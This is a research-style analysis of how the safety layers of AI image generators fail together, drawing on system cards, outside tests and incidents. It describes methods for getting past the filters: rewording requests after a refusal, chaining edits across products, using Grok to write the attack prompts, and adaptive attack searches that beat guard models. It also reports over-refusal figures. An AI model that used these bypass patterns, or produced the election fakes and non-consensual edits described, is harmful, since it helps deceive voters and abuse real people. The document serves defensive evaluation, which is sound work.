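For more on safety, the Nano Banana 2 card refers readers to the card for the underlying language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports changes from an earlier model, such as −3.1% on a test of text safety and −10.4% on unjustified refusals. These figures can't be converted into miss rates without the earlier model's rates, and they include the model's text answers, which are separate from its images. Google's cards therefore can't be used to set a limit on how much the layers' failures overlap. The FLUX.2 card from Black Forest Labs does at least describe filters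 at both input and output.

Two complaints on the companies' own forums suggest that false refusals occur in products whose cards give no figures for them, though two are too few to estimate a rate. In *API Issue*, a developer complains that the GPT-Image-2 API, even at its low moderation setting, rejects requests that always succeed in ChatGPT. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, someone in the lingerie trade describes a sudden run of refusals for ordinary product photographs.

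### Test prompts and real traffic

Developers choose the prompts, the grader and the figures they publish, and these choices can change the result considerably. In the first system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, 0.87% of attempts got an unsafe image past the filters. When OpenAI used the same product as a baseline for version 2.5, the figure was 1.64%. The prompts, the grader or the filters may have changed, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference in the later card.

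OpenAI warns that its adversarial prompts don't represent normal traffic, so neither figure is an estimate of how often users receive harmful images. φ depends on the mix of requests, so it could also differ in normal traffic.

Developers have plenty of traffic to measure. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). OpenAI also evaluates some layers in live use. The model card for its classifier of child sexual abuse images has sections on both offline and online evaluation (OpenAI, 2026).

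Measuring joint misses in live traffic is harder. The developer would have to switch off blocking for a sample of real requests, keep the resulting images away from users, and have people label them, including those that no layer had flagged. If one image in 100,000 were harmful and unflagged, reviewers would have to check about 2.7 million images to find 27. A practical study would probably combine a random sample with a larger sample of suspicious requests, then weight the results to match real traffic.

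Developers could most usefully publish the number of requests stopped by each combination of layers. Readers could then calculate φ for each pair, how many harmful images each layer stops that the others miss, and how many false refusals it adds. Three layers have eight combinations, including the one in which no layer stops the request. The manual tests of GPT-4o give separate counts for two of these and a total for the other six. The table shows the results per 1,000 requests of each kind. The 955 in the table includes harmful requests that produced harmless images, which a complete version would count separately.

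| Chat model | Prompt filter | Output check | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Passes | 29 | 856 |
| Stops | Passes | Passes | 16 | 85 |
| Passes | Stops | Passes | Not published | Not published |
| Passes | Passes | Stops | Not published | Not published |
| Stops | Stops | Passes | Not published | Not published |
| Stops | Passes | Stops | Not published | Not published |
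| Passes | Stops | Stops | Not published | Not published |
| Stops | Stops | Stops | Not published | Not published |
| Total of the six unpublished rows | | | 955 | 59 |

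## Outside tests and incidents in commercial products

Outsiders who test a commercial image generator get either a picture or a refusal. They rarely learn which layers checked the request, so when a harmful picture comes out, they have to infer the reason from other clues. There are three main explanations:

1. Several layers had instructions to stop the content, and all of them missed it, possibly because their misses are correlated.
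2. No layer had instructions to stop the content, because the company's policy allowed it or did not mention it.
3. The company's rules banned the content, but the company had switched off the safeguard that should have enforced them, or had never built one.

Two clues help to separate them: how the product responds to a plain request, and what the company's written policy covers.

| Response to a plain request | Written policy | Likely explanation |
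|---|---|---|
| Usually refuses, but sometimes complies | Bans the content | Layers missed it |
| Nearly always complies | Allows the content or omits it | Policy gap |
| Nearly always complies | Bans the content | Safeguard absent or switched off |

From outside, a filter that catches almost nothing looks the same as no filter at all.

### Fake election images

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether AI products would produce fake evidence for false claims about US elections. Lawrence Norden, one of its vice presidents, explained the design to Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team chose false stories that return at every election, such as stuffed ballot boxes, and asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake supporting material. Most of the chatbots declined, but xAI's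 Grok wrote the prompts, and the team ran them on the image tools.

In the spring of 2026, all six image generators produced fakes (EconoTimes, *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards*, 2026). The pictures included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters (Ahmed, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, 2026). Norden said that every tool made "at least a decent number" of deceptive items, but that description is too vague to compare with the success rates in attack studies.

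The team reran its image prompts in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real improvement only at OpenAI. Two other products got worse, and the remaining three changed little.

| Product | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasional realistic fakes | Cartoons, or a refusal |
| Gemini | Visible watermark on images | More realistic images, no visible watermark |
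| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

ChatGPT's spring results are the most informative about the layers. Its slower mode declined to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo and offered a version watermarked as fictional. It also refused to remove the watermark, but the faster mode removed it on request. The slower mode's refusal suggests that OpenAI's rules covered the memo, so the faster mode's compliance looks like a miss by the chat model. No later check stopped the image either, but those checks may have had no instructions to look for forged documents, and without such instructions a memo with a government seal looks harmless. The result could therefore be a miss by the chat model followed by a policy gap in the later checks.

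By October, the slower mode refused to produce the memo and the faster mode drew a cartoon of it. ChatGPT had produced realistic fakes only occasionally in the spring, so their absence in the retest could partly be luck. If one in five pictures were a realistic fake, a set of ten would contain none about 11% of the time. But luck would not explain the consistent change to a cartoon style, which suggests that OpenAI changed the model's training or instructions.

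The fake executive order is weaker evidence of a change at Meta. If a product refuses a prompt half the time, there is a 25% chance that it will refuse in one test and comply in the next, even if the company has changed nothing.

Gemini's images lost their visible watermark, which was a useful safeguard because most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not recognise AI-generated images, even their own. EconoTimes notes that an invisible watermark remained, but people need a suitable tool to detect it.

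Some products also changed the harmful detail instead of refusing. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway drew the scene with ordinary mail. The testers then used Gemini to replace the mail with ballots. Runway's picture was harmless by itself, and Gemini's safety layers had to check an edit to another product's image. Because this failure spanned two pipelines, it is not evidence that the layers within either one miss the same things.

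### Election rules and their enforcement

Public evidence supports the view that Grok had a policy gap. Ahmed quotes Grok's reply that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". A chatbot's account of its own rules is weak evidence, but Norden says that xAI posted Grok's instructions publicly and the list of banned activities does not include election disinformation. In a later test, Grok left out the remark but still wrote the prompts. The published instructions govern the chatbot, and xAI may have separate rules for checking images.

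A company's safety layers may not enforce everything in its rules for users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that studies online harm, obtained election disinformation in 41% of its test runs on several image generators. On Midjourney the figure was 65%, although Midjourney's guidelines prohibited attempts to influence an election. This high rate suggests that Midjourney had no effective safeguard for this rule, which is a simpler explanation than several good layers missing the same requests.

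All the generators in that test were weak against false pictures of voting, but only some were weak against false pictures of candidates. This may be because a filter can look for candidates' names, whereas a picture of a ballot box may be harmful only because of the story someone attaches to it.

Protection for candidates may not have lasted. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. This may be consistent with the Brennan Center's finding that OpenAI had improved, since the Brennan Center's examples concern the voting process and the two organisations may have tested different versions of the generator.

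A company can also decide to allow AI-generated pictures of politicians, not all of which are meant to mislead. Robinson's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* notes that Andrew Cuomo's campaign video was not meant to deceive voters, though it risked muddling the truth. If a company's policy allows such material, testers who count it as a filter failure are mistaking the company's decision for a fault in the filters.

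### Head coverings and dresses

In October 2026, the Guardian tested how AI assistants respond to requests to remove a woman's hijab from a picture. The newspaper ran the test after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted a picture of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to remove her hijab and bare her arms. It is unclear whether Odoul used AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026).

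The woman in the Guardian's test picture was AI-generated. The reporter also tried other head coverings and, for comparison, a dress. The table gives the results that SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes. A dash means the article gives no result.

| Item to remove | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijab | Removed | Removed | Refused, then removed after a change of wording |
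| Sikh man's turban | Removed | – | Removed after a change of wording |
| Nun's habit | Removed | – | Removed |
| Woman's dress | Refused | Refused | – |

ChatGPT's stated reason was that taking off a hijab changes a head covering, while taking off a dress exposes the body. Grok described removing the hijab as "a relatively straightforward clothing/hair change". Grok refused to remove the dress but then offered a less explicit version that could have shown the woman in underwear, so its protection against undressing was also limited.

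ChatGPT and Grok both had some safeguard against undressing that blocked the direct request to remove the dress, but both complied with the direct request to remove the hijab. The best explanation is therefore a policy gap, in which the definition of exposure covers the body but not the hair. If every layer uses this definition, they will all allow the edit.

The test does not show how many layers share the definition. The chat model may have refused the request for the dress before it reached any other layer, in which case the result reveals only the chat model's rule. The assistants' explanations are not good evidence on this point, since a chat model can give a plausible reason without access to the other layers' rules. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment.

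An output classifier that receives only the finished picture could not have caught this edit even with a broader definition, because a picture of a woman with uncovered hair is ordinary. The harm comes from the difference between that picture and the original, so a layer needs the user's instruction or both pictures to detect it. When an edit removes a dress, an ordinary output classifier can detect the nudity in the result. Some of OpenAI's recent monitors examine the generator's input together with the finished image, so the company could give them a rule about head coverings.

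Gemini's results are closer to a miss. It first refused to remove clothing or head coverings from photos of real people without their consent. Some part of the product therefore had a rule that covered the hijab, but it failed to apply that rule when the reporter asked for the same result in different words, and no later layer stopped the picture. If Google had given the later layers the same rule, this was a joint miss. Otherwise, only the chat model could have stopped the edit.

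### Mindgard's tests of ChatGPT and Grok

In June 2026, the BBC reported that researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security company, had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4. According to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026), OpenAI said it had added safeguards to block such requests, but the researchers said small changes still got around them.

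A policy gap is unlikely here, because OpenAI's system cards treat both kinds of content as unsafe. OpenAI's April system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 also describes checks on both the prompt and the finished image. The best-supported explanation is that the safety layers were present but missed the content, although outsiders can't confirm that every check was running during Mindgard's tests.

It is less clear that several layers failed in Grok's case. Mindgard used the same technique on Grok in July, and the prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). If a prompt gives no sign of what the generator will draw, a prompt filter may be right to pass it. Only the output check then has a fair chance of stopping the picture, so the product relies on one safeguard for that request, even if it has three.

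Even if both layers did miss something they should have caught, the case doesn't show that their misses were correlated, because a persistent tester would probably succeed either way. In OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, 0.87% of attempts to get forbidden content produced a harmful image that both layers missed. At that rate, someone would have an even chance of at least one success after about 80 attempts. If the two layers had failed independently, it would have taken about 110.

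The claim that small changes still worked suggests that OpenAI may have mainly trained its prompt checks to recognise the wording that Mindgard reported. New wording could then get past them, and the output check would still miss the resulting pictures. A better output check should be harder to evade by rewording, since the pictures would still be graphic. OpenAI also built the safeguards for Images 2.0 on the same foundations as those for Images 1.5, so an unfixed weakness could carry over.

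Grok's case is more ambiguous. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused to produce an image. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, which suggests that the safeguard works only some of the time. However, Grok's terms of service warn users that some requests may lead to sexual or violent output, so the company may allow some of the images that Mindgard counted as failures.

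One technique worked against products from two companies, which suggests that the products share a weakness. If their filters tend to miss the same kind of request, combining them might help less than a developer would expect.

### Grok's image editing in January 2026

Correlated misses are much less likely to explain the Grok scandal of early 2026. *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery* cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them involving children.

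If Grok's safeguards had let through 0.87% of attempts, as OpenAI's did in its adversarial tests, producing 3 million sexualised images would have taken about 345 million attempts, or 31 million a day. More likely, Grok's rules allowed much of this material, or it had no effective check on it. The comparison is rough, because "sexualised" can include pictures that OpenAI would also allow.

The record doesn't show whether the images of adults resulted from a permissive policy or a missing safeguard. The terms of service quoted by Axios in July mention "sexual situations" as possible output, which suggests that xAI accepted some sexual content. But this general warning doesn't establish that the company meant to allow edits of real people without their consent.

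A policy gap is less likely to explain the images of children. Norden says that Grok's published instructions ban child sexual abuse material. If the same ban applied in January, xAI failed to enforce its own rule. The number of images suggests that the safeguard was missing or very weak, though some may have fallen outside xAI's definition of the banned material.

On January 14, the social network X halted Grok's image-editing feature, but paying users still had access. Restricting a feature to paying users reduces the number of requests but does not make any filter more accurate. An ongoing lawsuit over alleged deepfake images of child sexual abuse may reveal more about which safeguards were in place.

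OpenAI and Google tightened their own safeguards after the scandal. A cybersecurity company had reported a flaw that let people use adversarial prompts to make intimate images with ChatGPT, and OpenAI fixed it. The need for adversarial prompts suggests that ChatGPT already had a safeguard that missed some requests.

### Why incidents give no failure rate

Every harmful image that reaches a user has got past every active safety layer. A collection of such incidents therefore excludes cases where one layer missed the content and another caught it, even if those cases are far more common.

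Suppose a product receives a million harmful requests and has two safety layers that each miss 10%. If the layers fail independently, 10,000 requests get past both, and 180,000 get past only one. If their failures have a correlation of φ = 0.3, 37,000 get past both. A journalist who found ten of the resulting pictures would write much the same story in either case, so readers could learn little from it about whether the failures were correlated.

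Companies occasionally publish how many requests their safeguards blocked. OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the two main parties' candidates in the month before the 2024 US election, as Greene et al. (2025) note. This count doesn't show the miss rate, which would have been about 1% if the safeguards had missed another 2,500 such requests and 50% if they had missed another 250,000. It also doesn't show how many of the rejected requests were harmless, or how many a second layer would have stopped if the first had missed them.

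Testers can create the same problem by trying many requests and publishing only the ones that work. Axios's report is more informative than most because it includes the journalists' unsuccessful attempts. The Brennan Center's repeat test also reduces this problem because it used the same prompts twice, but a prompt that produced a fake once may fail the next time by chance.

To estimate a success rate, testers would need to choose the requests in advance, run each one a fixed number of times, and publish the refusals as well as the pictures. The human-checked attacks on commercial products come closer to meeting these conditions than the incidents do.

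## Measurements on language-model safeguards

Two studies of language-model safeguards directly measure how much layers fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed checked how closely the results of repeated attacks agree when no safeguard is present, a control that the image studies so far lack. Yang recorded every layer's verdict on the same inputs. Among image developers, only OpenAI has come close to doing this, for ChatGPT Images 2.0. How much layers fail together is still an open question for language models too, and *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that work with data, lists it as a key one.

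### Seven safeguards around a chatbot

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with weak safety training. They then used an automated search to try to get harmful answers to 100 requests past each safeguard separately, in three runs with different random seeds.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusals | 75% |
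| Early-layer probe | Classifies the chatbot's internal activity at an early stage | 75% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks strange-looking text | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | Classifies the chatbot's internal activity halfway through | 73% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text to which the chatbot assigns a low probability | 72% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% |
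| Guard model | Checks the prompt and the answer with a separate language model | 3% |

Five of the seven safeguards made no measurable difference, and the guard model provided nearly all the protection. But its effectiveness depended on the attack, and a second kind of search, with about a thirtieth of the budget, got past it 19% of the time.

### The no-safeguard control

Two safeguards can fail on the same requests just because the chatbot answers those requests readily. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how high a correlation (φ) to expect for that reason alone by running the same attack three times with no safeguard and calculating φ between the runs. Any agreement between these runs must come from the requests, the chatbot, the attack or the grader. Two safeguards have to agree more than these runs do before their overlap suggests a shared weakness.

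The three control runs agreed with each other at φ = 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, or 0.62 on average. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five of these pairs exceeded 0.62, but by at most 0.026, much less than the spread between the three control values. Pairs that included the guard model had a φ of 0.11 or less, because the guard model blocked so much that it left few misses to compare.

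These safeguards are still far from independent. The control shows only that their overlap may depend little on which two a developer combines. Alotaibi and Ahmed also measured each request's difficulty by its success rate without safeguards. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association.

Difficulty accounted for only 34% on Llama-2, a second chatbot with stronger safety training, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for image pipelines. The control was also much less stable on Llama-2. Its first two runs agreed at φ = 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded that value. A third run lowered the average to 0.30, which eight of the 21 pairs exceeded. The attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few changes between runs could alter φ considerably.

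Grading errors don't seem to explain the main result. The automatic grader changed its verdict in 4.7% of repeated judgements of the same answer. When one of the researchers relabelled the hardest answers by hand, the control value fell only from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair without the guard model exceeded it.

### Testing the safeguards together

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts and counted the harmful answers that came out. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the prompts, so both delivered the chatbot's own answers. As a result, they had a φ of 1.00 with each other, which would normally mean that they share every blind spot. Each also had a φ of 1.00 with the chatbot running without a safeguard.

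An image study could make the same mistake by counting each harmful picture delivered as a failure. Two filters that never block anything would then appear perfectly correlated, because the generator alone would determine whether a harmful picture is delivered. Counting misses only among harmful pictures would make the problem obvious, because φ is undefined for a filter that misses all of them.

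The assembled stack blocked fewer attacks than expected from the separate tests. With the guard model removed, the attack succeeded 57% of the time against the other six safeguards together. In the separate tests, all six had failed on 47% of requests, and the best one alone had failed on 65%. Combining the six therefore lowered the attack's success rate by 8 percentage points relative to the best safeguard alone, less than half of the expected 18.

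The prediction for false refusals was also too low. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83. No safeguard had refused the other 23 by itself. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the chatbot's instructions, and these changes can produce new refusals in combination.

Image filters that only return a verdict can't interact in this way. If they all check the same prompt and picture, the stack refuses a request exactly when at least one filter refuses it. A product that rewrites prompts or steers the generator could still have this problem, because these steps change what later layers check.

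### Two similar checks and two different ones

Yang tested checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database or sending out a password. The checks should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 labelled actions. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns, and the other four were language models that classified each action. Yang calls these models judges, but "checkers" is clearer here because they act as safeguards.

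The table compares two of the pairs, with φ calculated from the counts. The last column gives the number of independent layers each pair is equivalent to.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | φ | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a checker | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) | −0.02 | 2.1 |
| Two checkers | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) | 0.43 | 1.3 |

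Adding the second checker to the first leaves about four times as many joint misses as adding the rules does, even though the second checker is slightly more accurate than the rules. A checker from DeepSeek overlapped with the others about as much as three checkers from a single vendor overlapped with each other. This fits other evidence, cited in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, that language models from different providers make correlated errors.

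The result for the rules is encouraging but does not establish independence. There were only seven joint misses, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a checker passed Yang's test for near-independence. On risky code collected by another team, where every layer missed most cases, such pairings were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

An independent layer can still be weak. The rules missed 53% of the harmful actions in one collection, which covered cloud services and other areas the rules were not written for. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught none of the actions that had got past any group of three checkers. A developer who looked only at the rule layer's miss rate would have expected the stack to improve.

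No attacker adapted to the layers in Yang's study, so the near-independence it found applies only to a fixed collection of actions. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a 71% attack success rate against a layered defence on which conventional attacks had scored 0%.

### Text and pictures as separate evidence

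Yang's rules and checkers used different methods on the same text. A prompt filter checks text and an output classifier checks an image, which is a reason to expect less overlap between them than between two language models that check the same text. OpenAI's φ of 0.08 for ChatGPT Images 2.0 is consistent with this.

But checking a second object helps only if a layer can recognise the harm in it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested this on image editors, which take a picture and an instruction from the user. (The lead author is a different Yang.) They paired each of 660 safe and unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. The table shows how often two of the editors returned an edited image for neutral and harmful instructions.

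| Instruction | Uploaded picture | Gemini allowed | GPT Image allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 89.4% | 93.2% |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Harmful | Safe | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| Harmful | Unsafe | 12.7% | 18.3% |

Both editors responded much more to the instruction than to the picture. With a neutral instruction, an unsafe picture reduced the share of allowed requests by about a sixth. If it had the same effect with a harmful instruction, Gemini would allow 11.1% of requests containing both, and GPT Image 15.4%. The actual figures are higher, although chance could explain the gap. In this test, there is no sign that checking the picture compensated for what the text check missed.

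The evidence is indirect because it comes from whole products' decisions about uploaded pictures, and an edit that a product allows may be harmless.

The effect of an unsafe picture also depended on the category of harm. In the sexual category, GPT Image allowed 60% of requests with safe pictures and 15% with unsafe ones. In the hate category, it allowed 66% with safe pictures and 68% with unsafe ones. A product may therefore have two useful checks for nudity but, in effect, only one for hateful images.

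### Shared models in image pipelines

New image filters may be becoming more alike. Zhang and colleagues explain that older classifiers adapt poorly when safety policies change, so researchers are turning to multimodal language models. A pipeline that uses one of these models to check the prompt and another to check the picture partly resembles Yang's two checkers. The correlation could be lower than his φ of 0.43, because the models would check different inputs. It would probably be higher for symbols that neither model understands, such as the green hat in the study of culture-specific harm.

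Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the shared chatbot to explain why their safeguards failed together, but testing this would have required changing the chatbot while keeping the safeguards fixed. Image generators allow a similar test for shared encoders. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed the training images that a safety classifier had flagged, then trained the same generator with three different text encoders. On a set of mostly adversarial prompts, the classifier flagged 16.6% of the images made with T5-Gemma, 14.7% with CLIP, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe concepts.

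These results show that the encoder affects how often the generator produces unsafe images, but not whether sharing an encoder makes a filter miss the same requests. A test could pair each generator, T5-Gemma and CLIP, with two prompt filters, one based on CLIP and one unrelated. If the prompts that the CLIP-based filter misses produce harmful images more often with the CLIP generator, and those that the unrelated filter misses do not, the shared encoder is a likely cause.

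Friedrich and colleagues have released their models, images and annotations to researchers, so part of this work is already done. They ran four safety classifiers on the same images, and the classifiers often disagreed. For one generator, the share of images flagged as unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four. Without human labels, researchers cannot tell whether a stricter classifier catches more harmful images or raises more false alarms.

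### Many pictures from one prompt

Image generation is random, so one prompt can produce both harmful and harmless pictures. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, generated ten images for each prompt. With no added safeguard, two automatic classifiers flagged the following shares:

| Generator | Images flagged | Prompts with at least one flagged image |
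|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 24.7% | 54.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 45.7% | 77.8% |

If every prompt for FLUX.1 Dev had the same 24.7% chance of producing a flagged image on each draw, about 94% of prompts would have produced at least one. Only 54% did, so some prompts must be much more likely than others to produce flagged images.

These numbers provide a rough no-safeguard control for images. If the chance of a flagged image varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a common choice, then the flags on two images generated from the same prompt have a φ of about 0.5 for both generators. Two safeguards tested on separately generated images could therefore appear strongly correlated just because they received the same prompts. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution, and the two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, were unreliable when compared with human judges.

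Because image generation is random, it is also important to say whether a miss rate applies to pictures or to prompts. Suppose a prompt filter and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful cases, independently. With one harmful picture per prompt, the joint miss rate is 1%. If a user generates ten harmful pictures from the same prompt, and the classifier's misses are independent across pictures, at least one gets past the classifier 65% of the time, so 6.5% of harmful prompts get a picture past both layers. If the classifier instead treats all pictures from the same prompt alike, the share stays at 1%.

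### An equivalent experiment on images

An image experiment could combine both studies' methods. It would start with about 1,000 harmful prompts across many categories, and harmless prompts on similar subjects to measure false refusals. Cheng and colleagues have already made a set of harmful prompts paired with the harmless ones in their benchmark, OVERT. The researchers would then do the following:

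1. Turn off all blocking and generate ten images per prompt with the unaltered generator. Repeat this with each version that has undergone concept erasure, using the same random seeds.
2. Run every prompt filter on every prompt and every output classifier on every image. Record each verdict, even if another layer would already have blocked the request.
3. Have people label the images without showing them the filters' verdicts.
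4. Calculate φ for each pair of filters on the images that people labelled harmful. Report the results by category and by difficulty.
5. Turn the safeguards back on, run the complete pipeline, and count both the harmful images delivered and the harmless requests refused.

The unaltered generator is the no-safeguard control. For erasers, the researchers would first calculate φ between two draws from this generator, scoring each image as harmful or not. They would then calculate φ between one eraser's results on the first draw and another eraser's results on the second. If φ is 0.5 in both cases, there is no evidence that the erasers share a particular weakness.

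Because prompt filters and output classifiers don't alter the pictures in this test, the control provides the same harmful images for every filter and shows which prompts produce harm most often. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) uses a similar score, the share of ten images that a safety checker flags.

A prompt that often produces harm isn't necessarily hard for filters to recognise. The researchers could estimate that difficulty with Yang's measure, the share of the other layers that miss the same case. They would need to try several sets of layers, because difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap in misses in Yang's data, depending on the layers and on how he counted a miss.

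At the rate for FLUX.1 Dev, about 540 of the 1,000 prompts would produce at least one harmful image. One harmful image from each of these prompts would be enough to detect a moderate correlation overall, but not in a category with only 50 prompts. Using all ten images from each prompt would help less than adding the same number of images from new prompts, because images from the same prompt tend to be alike.

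Human labels would be the main expense. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) collected about 32,000 ratings of 1,000 prompt-image pairs from 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds. Each person was paid $22.50 to rate about 50 images. At that rate, three ratings for each of 10,000 images would cost about $13,500, and every extra version of the generator would add the same amount.

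The raters often disagreed, with a reliability score of 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement. Rastogi and colleagues had chosen images that divided opinion, so agreement on a typical set would probably be higher. Still, labelling errors can distort φ, as they could in OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0. Publishing results for both a strict and a lenient definition of harm would show how much the labelling affects φ.

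The researchers should also record the exact version of every commercial model. In Yang's study, the provider substituted a different version of one checker in 50 of 112 batches, usually without notice. Such a change partway through an image test could be mistaken for a difference between categories.

Fixed prompts would still leave out attackers who adapt. To cover them, the researchers could attack the complete pipeline, with and without the safeguards, using at least two kinds of search and running each at least three times. With one kind of search alone, Alotaibi and Ahmed would have reported that their guard model let through only 3% of attacks. Only two runs on Llama-2 would have given them a control value of 0.50 instead of 0.30.
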